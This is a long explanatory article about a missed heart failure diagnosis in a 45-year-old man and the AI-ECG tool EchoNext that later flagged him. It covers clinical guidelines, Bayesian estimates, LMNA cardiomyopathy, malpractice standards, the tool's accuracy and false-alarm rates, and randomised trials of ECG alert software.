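Under the 2022 US guideline, which was in force when Quiros fell ill, doctors who suspect heart failure should take a chest X-ray and perform an echo "during initial evaluation". That wording comes from slides hosted by Go Red for Women, an American Heart Association campaign, and the slides give no number of hours. In *Management of Heart Failure* (2023), Ford, Dore and Bartlett summarise the same guideline for family doctors. They say that symptoms, an examination or changes on an ECG can each raise suspicion of heart failure, and that the doctor should then order an X-ray and a BNP test.

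On that reading, a breathless man with an abnormal ECG should have had a BNP test. The US societies also say that natriuretic peptides, such as BNP, are useful in patients with breathlessness, and they give that statement their highest grade for both strength and evidence. Under the guideline, critics therefore have a better case that the doctors should have ordered a BNP test, if they didn't, than that they should have ordered an echo. NewYork-Presbyterian says that Quiros's other laboratory tests were normal but doesn't list them. If BNP was one of them, the doctors had good reason to believe that his heart wasn't the problem, and they were unlucky. The ESC warns that some patients with end-stage heart failure have low natriuretic peptide levels.

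An emergency doctor could also defend not ordering the test. Long, Koyfman and Gottlieb (2019), in *Diagnosis of Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department*, found that natriuretic peptide tests don't significantly change emergency treatment, deaths or readmissions. That is a fair argument against testing every breathless patient, but a much weaker one against testing a patient with an unexplained ECG and a raised cardiac marker, because a single result could decide whether he goes home.

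Silvers and colleagues recommend lung ultrasound when the diagnosis of acute heart failure is uncertain, provided the department has the equipment and the doctor knows how to use it. They rate the evidence as moderately certain. Their policy applies only to patients in whom doctors already suspect heart failure.

None of these recommendations sets a deadline that the doctors in Queens clearly missed. ESC's 2021 guideline recommends an echo on admission for acute heart failure, but adds "if possible" when describing the first work-up. Its 2016 guideline suggested a scan within 48 hours of admission for most new cases. ESC replaced the 2021 guideline in 2026, and the 39 new recommendations that Guideline Central (2026) lists include nothing on the timing of an echo. A patient in shock needs a scan immediately. For a stable man with a normal oxygen level, an appointment within a few days might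 have been acceptable, as long as the doctors booked it.

### How much the abnormal ECG should have mattered

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a single finding should change a doctor's estimate. It works with odds, which are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The calculation needs a starting probability, and we have to assume one for Quiros. Across the studies that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, 29% to 79% of the breathless patients had acute heart failure. But patients in such studies are typically in their sixties or seventies, and a 45-year-old who has just breathed wildfire smoke is surely at lower risk. If the doctors started at 10%, the odds were 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. Wang and colleagues give a ratio of 2.2 for any abnormality on the ECG,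 which raises the odds to about 0.24, or a probability of about 20% (0.24 ÷ 1.24).

The table shows how the answer changes with the starting probability, and how two other results would have changed it. Each column applies only one result.

| Assumed starting probability | After an abnormal ECG (ratio 2.2) | After B-lines on lung ultrasound (ratio 7.4) | After a BNP below 100 (ratio 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
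| 5% | 10% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 1% |
| 20% | 35% | 65% | 3% |
| 40% | 59% | 83% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues warn against multiplying together the ratios for all of Quiros's results, because many findings have the same underlying cause and multiplying them would count the same evidence twice. The calculation therefore leaves out the raised marker, which would raise the probability, and the clear X-ray, which would lower it or leave it about the same. The ratio for the ECG is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 3.1, so a patient who starts at 10% could end up anywhere from 15% to 26%. The ratio also covers every kind of ECG abnormality, from a harmless quirk to clear signs of damage.

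Even so, the result helps explain both why the doctors missed heart failure and why they were criticized. Heart failure was probably not the most likely diagnosis, so doctors looking for the best single explanation could reasonably have chosen asthma. But a one-in-five chance of heart failure, or even one in ten, is far too high to ignore. A normal BNP would have lowered the chance to about 1%, while B-lines on an ultrasound would have raised it to close to 50%.

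### How often emergency doctors miss heart failure

In the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, emergency doctors' initial judgement identified only 61% of the breathless patients who had heart failure. That makes the doctors in Queens look fairly ordinary, but the figure is a harsh measure because it reflects what doctors thought early in the visit, before they had all the results. In one large study they included, doctors apparently got credit for suspecting heart failure only if they rated it at least 80% likely.

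Patients with a history of asthma or COPD offer a closer comparison, because their doctors had an obvious alternative explanation. When doctors put the chance of heart failure at 20% or less, 9% of the patients had it. Neither number measures how many people went home with undiagnosed heart failure, which is the mistake at issue. The studies are also more than 20 years old, and bedside ultrasound has become much more common since.

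Error rates for emergency medicine as a whole are even more contentious. In 2022, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a review that estimated that 5.7% of emergency patients receive a wrong diagnosis. The American College of Emergency Physicians and other groups objected. The estimate came from three small studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland, and critics doubted that it applied to American hospitals. Some also argued that an emergency doctor's main job is to find immediate danger, so a provisional diagnosis that another doctor later corrects isn't always an error.

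Part of the disagreement is about who decides whether a patient had heart failure. deSouza and Martindale point out that heart failure researchers usually rely on two or more doctors who read the records afterwards, because no objective test is definitive. The error rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated across all visits or only among patients with heart failure. Suppose that 2 in every 100 breathless patients under 50 have heart failure and that doctors miss half of them (both numbers are invented). The doctors would miss heart failure in only 1% of visits, but in 50% of the patients who had it.

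### What LMNA disease does to an ECG

The disease that Quiros inherited often shows up on an ECG, sometimes years before the heart weakens. Faults in the LMNA gene tend to damage the tissue that carries the electrical signal from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones. The delay between the first small bump and the tall spike on the ECG then grows beyond its usual limit of a fifth of a second. Later, some signals may fail to get through, and the patient may need a pacemaker. Many patients also develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, or dangerously fast rhythms in the lower ones. Scar tissue in the heart's wall can produce an ECG pattern that looks like an old heart attack.

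The US cardiology societies list electrical conduction problems at an early age as a clue to inherited heart muscle disease. They suggest asking whether any relative had a pacemaker before 65, and they recommend taking a three-generation family history once a doctor has diagnosed cardiomyopathy. Asking about sudden deaths or pacemakers in the family takes a few seconds, and the answer could have made the doctors in Queens more suspicious. The hospital's summary doesn't mention the patient's family history.

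None of this establishes what Quiros's own ECG showed. Gina Kolata reported that it raised the possibility of coronary disease, which would be consistent with scarring from LMNA disease but also with many other things. A slightly long delay is also fairly common in healthy people, so a doctor could notice one and reasonably think little of it.

### The missing facts and the meaning of malpractice

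A few details could make the discharge look reasonable or very hard to defend. Many emergency doctors would also have sent him home if the troponin was barely above the limit and hadn't changed two hours later, the ECG looked much like an older one, the neck veins and legs were normal, and the doctors booked a cardiology appointment for that week. Few experts would defend the discharge if the troponin was several times the limit, the ECG suggested damage to the heart, nobody examined his neck or legs, and he left with an inhaler and no follow-up.

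The follow-up plan may matter most, because it would show whether the doctors had recognised that the ECG and the marker still needed an explanation. Elias's team ordered the echo after the AI flagged the ECG, which suggests nobody else had arranged one. But Quiros could have been waiting to see a cardiologist.

Even a bad miss is not automatically malpractice, the usual American term for negligence by a doctor. In US law, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, failed to do what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances, and caused him real harm as a result. A missed diagnosis alone doesn't prove this, because competent doctors also miss diseases that look like something else. Expert witnesses usually argue over what a competent doctor would have done. They may cite guidelines, but a guideline doesn't settle the question, and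 Silvers and colleagues state that their guideline is not meant as a legal standard of care.

Quiros would probably have found harm the hardest part to prove. He had his echo about a week later, and his heart kept getting worse even with treatment. His lawyer would have had to show that starting treatment a week earlier would have made a difference. If he had collapsed at home a month later, still using an inhaler for asthma, he or his family could have had a much stronger case over the same decisions.

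## What EchoNext can detect in an ECG

EchoNext is fairly good at identifying people with structural heart disease from an ECG, and better than cardiologists who have only the same ECG. In its largest test, it flagged about 74% of the patients who had the disease and about 25% of those who didn't. It is best at detecting hearts that pump weakly, as Quiros's did. But a flag means only that the patient is more likely to have the disease, and EchoNext doesn't give a medical explanation for it. The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on which patients get the ECG.

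### From the ECG to the alert

A standard ECG records about ten seconds of electrical activity in 12 leads. Elias's team has released 100,000 of the ECGs it worked with, and *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) describes their format. Each lead has 250 measurements a second, which makes 30,000 numbers per patient. The EchoNext model combines the ECG with seven other values, which NewYork-Presbyterian lists as age, sex, the rates at which the upper and lower chambers beat, and three time intervals. One interval is the delay before the signal reaches the lower chambers, which LMNA disease tends to lengthen. The others are the time the signal takes to spread through those chambers and the time they take to fire and recharge.

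The software is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that detects small shapes in a signal and then combinations of them. It slides a short row of numbers called a filter along the signal. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the measurements underneath and adds up the results. A filter of −1, 2, −1 gives 2 when it passes over a sharp peak (0, 1, 0), but 0 when it passes over a flat stretch (1, 1, 1) or a steady slope (1, 2, 3). Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as a wide spike in one lead together with a flattened wave in another. The program sets the filters' numbers itself during training, repeatedly adjusting them to bring its estimates closer to the right answers.

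Elias and Finer count an ECG as positive if an echo within the following year showed at least one of 11 abnormalities. These include an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a heart wall at least 1.3 centimetres thick, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and a valve with a moderate or severe leak. The model gives a score for each abnormality and a combined score for having any of them. A high score means that disease is likely but doesn't show how severe it is, because an ejection fraction of 44% counts as positive just as Quiros's 10% does.

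This method also has a built-in bias, as Elias and Finer acknowledge. Every patient in the data had an echo, usually because a doctor had a reason to order one. The "healthy" examples are therefore mostly people whose hearts had caused some concern, and they don't represent the general public.

Someone then has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. A lower cut-off finds more disease but causes more false alarms. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers used a cut-off of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they compared EchoNext with cardiologists. The FDA-cleared version gives a yes or no for structural heart disease and, if yes, may also name one or more of six specific forms. Neither Kolata nor the hospital gives Quiros's score or the cut-off used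 in the SAGE trial.

### Why a flag comes without a reason

Guidelines describe the ECG signs of an irregular rhythm, so a colleague can check a doctor's diagnosis against them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* that doctors have no such description for most structural heart disease. EchoNext predicts echo findings directly from the ECG signal, using a huge number of filter values that have no individual medical meaning. Zhou and colleagues note that highlighting the most influential part of the ECG often doesn't help. A doctor who receives a flag can decide whether to order an echo, but can't check how EchoNext reached its prediction.

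Zhou and colleagues, mainly at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing, tried a more transparent method. A neural network estimated the probability of each of 71 ordinary ECG diagnoses. For each diagnosis, a second, simpler model fitted a curve that doctors can inspect, showing how the risk of structural heart disease changes with that probability. It then added up the results. On the Columbia data, this method did slightly better than EchoNext-Mini, a smaller model that Elias's team has made public, even with only 30% of the training data.

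Their result bears on Elias's claim that AI finds patterns people can't see. If estimates for 71 familiar diagnoses carry as much information as EchoNext-Mini extracts, then much of what the software detects may be familiar abnormalities, weighed more consistently than a person could. The result doesn't prove this, because a neural network can assign a 20% probability to an abnormality too faint for any doctor to mention. The full EchoNext is also more accurate than EchoNext-Mini and may use additional information.

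Abbaoui and colleagues describe another model, AiTiALVSD, which screens for a low ejection fraction. Its predictions depended most on faults in the heart's electrical conduction and on atrial fibrillation. LMNA disease often causes both. EchoNext may therefore have flagged Quiros partly because of an electrical delay that a doctor could have measured, but nobody has published what raised his score.

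### Accuracy in New York and elsewhere

The main study of EchoNext is *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI*, which Poterucha, Jing and colleagues published in Nature in July 2025. This section relies on accounts of its results from later papers, the hospital and the trade press. The most detailed account is a review by Abbaoui and colleagues, which Poterucha and Elias co-wrote.

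In 2025, NewYork-Presbyterian said the developers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million ECG–echo pairs, but in 2026 it gave the number as more than 700,000. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025), a news article about the study, probably explains the difference. The whole collection had 1,245,273 pairs from 230,318 patients, and the developers trained the model on 796,816 of them, from about 150,000 patients. They set aside the other patients for checking and testing and used only one ECG from each, which left roughly 368,000 pairs unused.

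Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EchoNext scored 0.85 in the hospitals where its developers trained it and between 0.78 and 0.80 in other health systems. It detected some diseases much better than others, with AJMC reporting 0.90 for a weak left ventricle, which was Quiros's main problem, and 0.77 for a thickened heart wall.

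The largest test is in a summary that Elias's company prepared and the FDA (2026) published. It covers 102,219 patients in four health systems in the United States and Canada, who each had an ECG and an echo within 30 days of each other. Their median age was 66. The company describes the study as both "retrospective" and "prospectively enrolled", so it isn't clear whether researchers recruited patients for the test or used existing records. The table gives the results for structural heart disease as a whole and for four of the six specific forms.

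| Condition | Patients who had it | Flagged among those with it | Flagged among those without it | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 24.8% | 61.6% |
| Weak left ventricle | 11.3% | 80.1% | 19.6% | 34.8% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 16.1% | 42.2% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 4.5% | 54.9% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Severely thickened left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 14.2% |

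The specific labels miss many patients. The label for a narrowed aortic valve missed 45% of the people who had the condition. Even with the general label, about 15% of the patients EchoNext did not flag had structural heart disease. The clearance therefore covers using the software alongside normal care to find people who need a scan. A doctor should not use a negative result to decide that a patient doesn't need a scan.

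Most of this evidence comes from EchoNext's developers or their company. An independent study by Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested only EchoNext-Mini. It used the records of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, 47% of whom had structural heart disease. The model's AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' test data. A small drop like this is common when a model is used at a new hospital.

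Part of that 0.790 comes from telling old patients from young ones. EchoNext-Mini receives the patient's age, and in Boston 32% of patients under 65 had structural heart disease, compared with 70% of those aged 80 or more. Within each age group, where age helps much less, the AUROC was lower, at 0.773 for patients under 65 and 0.732 for the oldest. For judging how well the model would pick out a sick 45-year-old from others of roughly his age, 0.773 is a better guide than 0.790.

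Otabor and colleagues also checked whether the scores work as probabilities. The combined score did, predicting disease in 44% of patients on average when 47% had it. The scores for individual diseases were far too high. On average, EchoNext-Mini gave patients a 40% chance of having a narrowed aortic valve when only 5% had one, and a 39% chance of having a significant amount of fluid around the heart when only 0.6% had it. These scores were also too high on the developers' own data, so the problem comes from the model rather than the Boston records.

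The scores still rank patients reasonably well, and most of the error can be fixed by multiplying the model's odds by the odds of the disease in the training data. If 5% of the training patients had a narrowed valve, those odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. A score of 40% has odds of 0.67, and 0.67 × 0.053 is about 0.035, which is a probability of just over 3%. A doctor who took the uncorrected 40% literally would greatly overestimate the patient's risk. The cleared product avoids this problem by giving only a yes or no.

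### The comparison with 13 cardiologists

In the most widely quoted result, EchoNext's accuracy was 77% and cardiologists' was 64%, or 69% when they could see its prediction. Accuracy here is the share of all answers that were right, including correct answers about patients without disease. EchoNext found 72.6% of the patients with disease. NewYork-Presbyterian wrongly presents the 77% as the share of structural heart problems that EchoNext identified, and Physics World does much the same.

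The cardiologists competed with the AI on 150 ECGs, not the 3,200 stated in the hospital's press release. There were 3,200 reviews, because 13 cardiologists judged ECGs first without the AI's prediction and then with it. If all 13 had judged all 150 ECGs both ways, there would have been 3,900 reviews, so they seem to have averaged about 123 ECGs each.

The percentages in Abbaoui and colleagues' review are consistent with a set of 62 patients with disease and 88 without. The table uses that split to show the results as numbers of patients, with the cardiologists' average performance scaled to all 150 patients.

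| Who judged the ECGs | Correct, of 150 | Diseased patients found, of 62 | False alarms, of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 116 (77.3%) | 45 (72.6%) | 17 (19.3%) |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext's prediction | 104 (69.2%) | 40 (64.7%) | 24 (27.6%) |
| Cardiologists alone | 96 (64.0%) | 38 (61.1%) | 30 (33.9%) |

EchoNext found more disease than the cardiologists and raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage didn't come just from flagging patients more readily. The cardiologists did poorly, given that calling all 150 patients healthy would have been right 59% of the time. When they were shown EchoNext's prediction, the cardiologists would have done better by copying it than by combining it with their own judgement. With only 150 ECGs, EchoNext's true accuracy could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower, but its lead over unaided cardiologists is probably real.

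AJMC reports that the cardiologists were right about 69% of the ECGs that looked clinically normal but only 62% of those that looked abnormal, while EchoNext's accuracy stayed at 77%. This supports Elias against Prasad, because even when cardiologists can see that an ECG like Quiros's is abnormal, they often can't tell from it whether the heart's structure is diseased.

But doctors don't normally have to decide from an ECG alone. The cardiologists in the study saw the ECG, its standard measurements, and the patient's age and sex. JUCM's *AI Model Expands ECG’s Diagnostic Potential*, an article in an urgent-care journal, points out that they had no history or examination. The comparison was fair, since EchoNext had no more information than they did. But it left out the kind of information that Prasad thinks should have led to an echo for Quiros, such as his breathlessness, his smoking and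 the raised cardiac marker. The study shows that EchoNext beats cardiologists at judging ECGs for structural disease. To find out whether it beats careful doctors examining a patient, researchers would have to give the doctors all the information they normally have.

### False alarms and the demand for echoes

The study of nearly 85,000 patients whose doctors didn't know about EchoNext lasted eight months and included only people who had never had an echo. The developers then followed the patients for a year. EchoNext flagged 9%, or about 7,650 people. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, 55% of those people, or about 4,200, had an echo anyway. The hospital says nearly three quarters of these echoes found structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for first echoes. If the share was 74%, about 3,100 people had the disease and 1,100 were false alarms.

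Doctors found those 3,100 patients without help from EchoNext. It might have helped the other 3,450, whom it flagged but nobody scanned. The hospital says the estimate of about 2,000 extra diagnoses assumes that these patients had the same rate of disease as the scanned patients. However, that rate would give about 2,550. The researchers may have made an adjustment that the hospital doesn't mention.

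Even 2,000 could be too many. Doctors order echoes for people with symptoms, murmurs or worrying histories, so the patients they scanned were probably sicker than those they didn't scan. Nobody knows how much sicker, so the table shows the overall count under three assumptions.

| Assumed share of unscanned patients with disease | Extra diagnoses | True alarms, of 7,650 | False alarms, of 7,650 | Flags that were correct |
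|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74%, as in the scanned group | 2,550 | 5,650 | 2,000 | 74% |
| 50% | 1,725 | 4,825 | 2,825 | 63% |
| 25% | 860 | 3,960 | 3,690 | 52% |

Even in the last row, about half of the flags are correct and the hospital finds one new patient for every four extra echoes, which is a good yield for a screening test. Scanning the remaining 3,450 people would have added about 430 echoes a month. At an hour each, that is full-time work for two or three technicians, and doctors would also have to interpret the scans.

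If one in five of the 85,000 patients had an abnormal ECG, scanning everyone with an abnormality would require 17,000 echoes, more than twice as many as scanning everyone EchoNext flagged. If half did, it would require 42,500. The number of echoes Prasad's narrower rule would require is unknown, because no study has reported how many breathless patients have both an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker.

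A clinic that starts using the cleared version may get many more false alarms than the developers did. In the FDA data, EchoNext flagged a quarter of the patients who had no structural heart disease. It flagged only 9% of the patients in New York, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower. The developers may have set a higher cut-off, or people who have never needed an echo may have more normal ECGs, or both.

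The rarer the disease, the larger the share of flags that are false. If the cleared version were as accurate as it was in the FDA data, and a clinic used it on 1,000 people, 100 of whom had structural heart disease, it would correctly flag 74 of them and wrongly flag 223 of the other 900. Only one flag in four would be right. For leaking valves, the company estimates that 42% of flags are correct when 16.4% of patients have one, but only 16% are correct when 5% do.

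Hospitals could also use these scores to decide whom to scan first. Otabor and colleagues imagined a hospital that could scan only a tenth of the study's patients. Scanning those with the highest scores would find 19% of all disease cases, compared with 10% if the hospital chose at random. Half of the patients had disease, so even a perfect method would have found only about 20%. The gain in practice would be smaller than the comparison with random selection suggests, because doctors already scan urgent cases first.

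Other researchers want to use AI to cancel unnecessary scans, which could make room for the extra ones. More than 40% of first outpatient heart scans show nothing significant, according to Arends, Ahmetagic and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*. Their Dutch model is separate from EchoNext, and they chose its cut-off to miss as few people as possible. It would have put off 1,130 of 4,024 scans and missed 41 patients with significant disease, none of whom had severe disease.

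### Breathless patients in the emergency department

None of these tests directly examined whether a patient's shortness of breath was caused by the heart, which is what Quiros's doctors had to determine. Yu, Walker and colleagues (2025) did examine this in *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram to Evaluate Patients With Dyspnea*, but with a different model, from the Mayo Clinic. It estimates from an ECG whether the pressure in the left ventricle is too high as it fills. They ran the model on the ECGs of 2,412 patients who had come to the emergency department short of breath, and compared the results with the final diagnoses in the patients' records.

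The heart was the cause in 966 patients, or 40%. The model estimated high pressure in 1,245 patients, and 63% of those had a cardiac cause, compared with 16% of the rest. By those counts, it correctly identified 81% of the cardiac cases and 68% of the others.

The paper itself gives very different figures. It reports that the model caught 93% of cardiac cases and cleared 14% of the others, with an AUROC of 0.63, which is poor. These figures can't describe the whole group, because they would make the model right about 46% of the time, and the paper reports 64%. They fit a group in which 63% of patients had a cardiac cause. That is the share among the patients with high estimated pressure, so Yu and colleagues may have calculated the figures for those patients alone. If so, the model did much better than its published AUROC suggests.

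The patients were also very unlike Quiros. Their median age was 70, and 56% already had a history of heart failure. The researchers excluded people whose diagnosis remained unclear, the patients doctors most need help with. They didn't compare the model with natriuretic peptide tests or bedside ultrasound.

Another study did compare an ECG program with a natriuretic peptide. Abbaoui and colleagues describe a test of ECG Buddy, a program developed in Korea, on 22,599 emergency visits in the United States. The task was to find patients with an ejection fraction below 40%. The program had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for NT-proBNP. The difference is large, but the task favoured the ECG because many people have heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, and a high NT-proBNP in one of them would have counted as a false alarm. The comparison is more relevant to a patient like Quiros,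 whose ejection fraction was very low.

If Quiros had a 10% chance of heart failure before his tests, an abnormal ECG of any kind would have raised it to about 20%, and an EchoNext flag for a weak left ventricle would have raised it to roughly 31%. The 31% is based on FDA data in which EchoNext flagged 80.1% of patients with a weak left ventricle and 19.6% of those without one, a ratio of about four to one. The calculation treats a weak ventricle and heart failure as the same thing, which is only roughly right. A score far above the cut-off would have raised the chance further.

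A flag from EchoNext would therefore have been a good reason to order an echo, but the doctors would still have thought something other than heart failure was more likely. B-lines on a lung ultrasound would have been stronger evidence of heart failure. But a doctor has to suspect a heart problem before doing the ultrasound, while EchoNext runs even when no one suspects one.

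## Whether AI alerts improve patients' outcomes

Quiros's case proves that an AI alert can lead doctors to a deadly heart disease they have missed. Nobody knows what would have happened to him without the alert, so his case doesn't prove that it saved his life, and it is little evidence of how often such alerts help. To find that out, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors get the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't. Trials of other ECG software have found that alerts modestly increase diagnoses of weak hearts, but haven't shown that these extra diagnoses save lives. No randomised trial of EchoNext appears to have published results by early December 2026.

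### What would have happened without the alert

The alert could help Quiros only by leading to an echo, then a diagnosis, then treatment, and finally a longer life. At each step, the alert's effect includes only what wouldn't have happened without it.

The alert clearly brought Quiros's echo forward, but he might have had one before long anyway. When EchoNext ran without doctors' knowledge, 55% of the people it flagged still had an echo. Many of them presumably had doctors who were already worried about their hearts, whereas Quiros's doctors had concluded he had asthma. But his heart was failing quickly, and an inhaler wouldn't have kept him out of hospital for long.

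Once the patient had an echocardiogram, doctors were almost certain to diagnose him, because an ejection fraction of 10% is very hard to miss. Without the alert, they would still have found his disease later, unless he died first.

Heart failure drugs didn't stop his decline, so an earlier diagnosis probably helped mainly by giving doctors time to prepare. Before a transplant, doctors have to check a patient's other organs and immune system, which is easier when he isn't in a crisis. They could also watch for the dangerous heart rhythms that LMNA disease causes, and perhaps implant a defibrillator to stop them. The published accounts don't mention whether he had one.

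How much the alert helped him survive depends on what would have happened without it. He might have come back within a few weeks, still breathless but stable, and seen a doctor who ordered an echo. He would then probably have had much the same treatment a little later. He might instead have arrived in shock, with his heart no longer pumping enough blood to his organs, and had a much worse chance of living long enough for a transplant. Or he might have died suddenly at home, in which case the alert saved his life.

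Kolata's statement that AI "most likely saved" the patient's life is correct only if he would probably have died without the alert. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely that was. He needed a transplant within six months, so a crisis was quite likely, but a man that ill was also likely to return to a hospital soon.

Abbaoui and colleagues write that 8.1% of patients who wait more than 90 days for an echo have a major cardiovascular event within a year, compared with 3.1% of those who wait less. They cite no study for these figures, and people who wait that long may have worse access to other care, which would harm them even if waiting for the echo did not.

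### Why successes get published

No journal would publish a case in which EchoNext raised a false alarm and an echo showed that the patient's heart was normal. EchoNext also missed about a quarter of the sick patients in its largest test. Such misses usually go unreported because no alert prompts anyone to look. If EchoNext had failed to flag Quiros and he had died, his death would have looked like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

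Large numbers of ECGs also make a dramatic success almost inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the nearly 500,000 ECGs that Elias's team analyses each year comes from somebody with an undiagnosed heart as weak as Quiros's, or about 50 people a year. A useless program that flagged 9% of ECGs at random would still flag four or five of them, and its developers could truthfully report that it had led to a life-saving diagnosis. A single case therefore can't show that EchoNext does better than chance, although other evidence shows that it does far better.

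### The trial that flagged Quiros

NewYork-Presbyterian describes SAGE, the trial in which EchoNext read Quiros's ECG, without saying whether it has a comparison group or what its main outcome is. More is public about CACTUS (Capitalizing on Artificial Intelligence to Capture Undiagnosed Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms). This Columbia project, which has funding from the US National Institutes of Health, also tests EchoNext in emergency departments.

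SAGE and CACTUS may well be the same trial, or parts of one programme, though neither the hospital nor the CACTUS documents say so. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* announced a trial of EchoNext in eight emergency departments, and Physics World reported in August 2025 that the trial would end in 2026. Abbaoui and colleagues also say CACTUS will involve eight departments. But more than a year after SAGE flagged Quiros, they still described CACTUS as a future trial, so SAGE could be an earlier study. A summary of the CACTUS grant, *Using AI to find hidden structural heart problems from ECGs*, gives six departments, which may be an older plan.

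CACTUS will enrol patients aged 40 or over who have an ECG in the emergency department and get a high score from EchoNext. They must have no known structural heart disease, no previous echo, and no echo planned when the visit ends. The researchers will randomly assign each patient to usual care or an outpatient echo. The main outcome is the number of new diagnoses of structural heart disease after 90 days and after a year. The researchers will also count how often a diagnosis leads to a change in treatment that guidelines recommend or consider reasonable.

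If SAGE follows similar rules, the researchers would have waited until Quiros's doctors had finished with him, and would have planned all along to call him back after he went home. That would explain why he got his echo a week later even though EchoNext reads an ECG within ten minutes. The developers had prepared for such callbacks. In November 2024, the emergency physician Brock Daniels, in *Implementation of a Deep Learning Model Using Electrocardiogram Tracings to Address Disparities*, described linking EchoNext to an alert in the patient's electronic record. A tele-paramedicine team, which already cared for patients outside the hospital, would then arrange the echo and any cardiology appointments so that emergency staff wouldn't have to. Nobody has said whether this team called Quiros.

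The same rules would mean his doctors had no echo planned when they discharged him, though they could still have referred him to a cardiologist.

Chance may also have played a part in Quiros getting a call. If SAGE assigns patients randomly, as CACTUS does, he could have ended up in the usual-care group with the same ECG and score, and nobody would have called him. Researchers can justify withholding the alerts as long as they don't know whether the extra scans do more good than harm. The patients in such a group also provide the best available evidence of what would have happened to Quiros without the alert.

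CACTUS will almost certainly find more disease in the group that gets echoes, because most patients in the other group won't be scanned. The size of the difference will matter more than whether there is one, and changes in treatment will matter even more. The trial won't show whether EchoNext chooses patients better than a simple rule, such as scanning every breathless patient with an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker, because that would require a third group.

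A second trial of EchoNext, HEART-AI, is under way at the Montreal Heart Institute. Its target is 16,160 patients, according to *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*, a copy of its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Doctors read ECGs on a platform that shows EchoNext's score for some patients and hides it for others, and the researchers measure how long it takes to diagnose structural heart disease. The trial is closer to ordinary practice than CACTUS because a doctor who sees the score still has to decide whether to order a scan. Abbaoui and colleagues say the researchers will also use Quebec's health records to track major cardiovascular events, so the trial might eventually show whether faster diagnosis keeps people healthier.

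### Trials that found more weak hearts

The first large randomised trial of this kind of software was EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021. They tested a Mayo Clinic model that screens for a low ejection fraction, which they defined as 50% or less. According to *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation*, a review of the field, the trial involved 22,641 patients and 120 care teams at 45 US clinics and hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned each team either to receive alerts about its patients or to receive none.

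Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the group without alerts, a difference of about five people per 1,000. Among patients with a positive AI result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Alerts made these patients more likely to have an echo, but about half still didn't have one. Doctors without alerts made three quarters as many diagnoses, so most of those in the alert group would probably have happened anyway.

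*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 patients on the non-cardiology wards of a Taipei hospital. The researchers assigned patients to groups by medical record number. If the software classified a patient in the alert group as high-risk, the doctor saw a warning on screen. The table combines the paper's counts for high-risk and low-risk patients.

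| Within 30 days | With alerts (6,840 patients) | Without alerts (6,791 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echo | 1,129 | 1,140 |
| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 31–50% | 86 | 53 |
| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 30% or less | 18 | 18 |
| Died | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Doctors who received alerts found more disease without ordering more scans, so they must have been better at choosing whom to scan. One reason may be that they consulted cardiologists about high-risk patients more often, in 29.3% of cases compared with 23.5% for doctors without alerts.

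The third row, which matters most for Quiros, shows that the alerts made no difference to how many very weak hearts doctors found. This suggests that doctors usually notice such patients without help. But these patients were in hospital, where staff could notice if they got worse. Quiros had been sent home, so the trial is a poor guide to how soon anyone would have noticed his condition.

The extra diagnoses could still be valuable. Most were in people with an ejection fraction between 31% and 40%, and several drugs lengthen the lives of heart failure patients in that range. The trial was too short to show this benefit, because 30 days gives those drugs very little time to prevent deaths.

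Tsai and colleagues also changed their main outcome. They had registered a trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less within 90 days. They raised the limit to 50%, shortened the follow-up to 30 days and updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after they stopped enrolling patients. They explain the changes openly, but the higher limit adds the milder cases in which the alerts helped.

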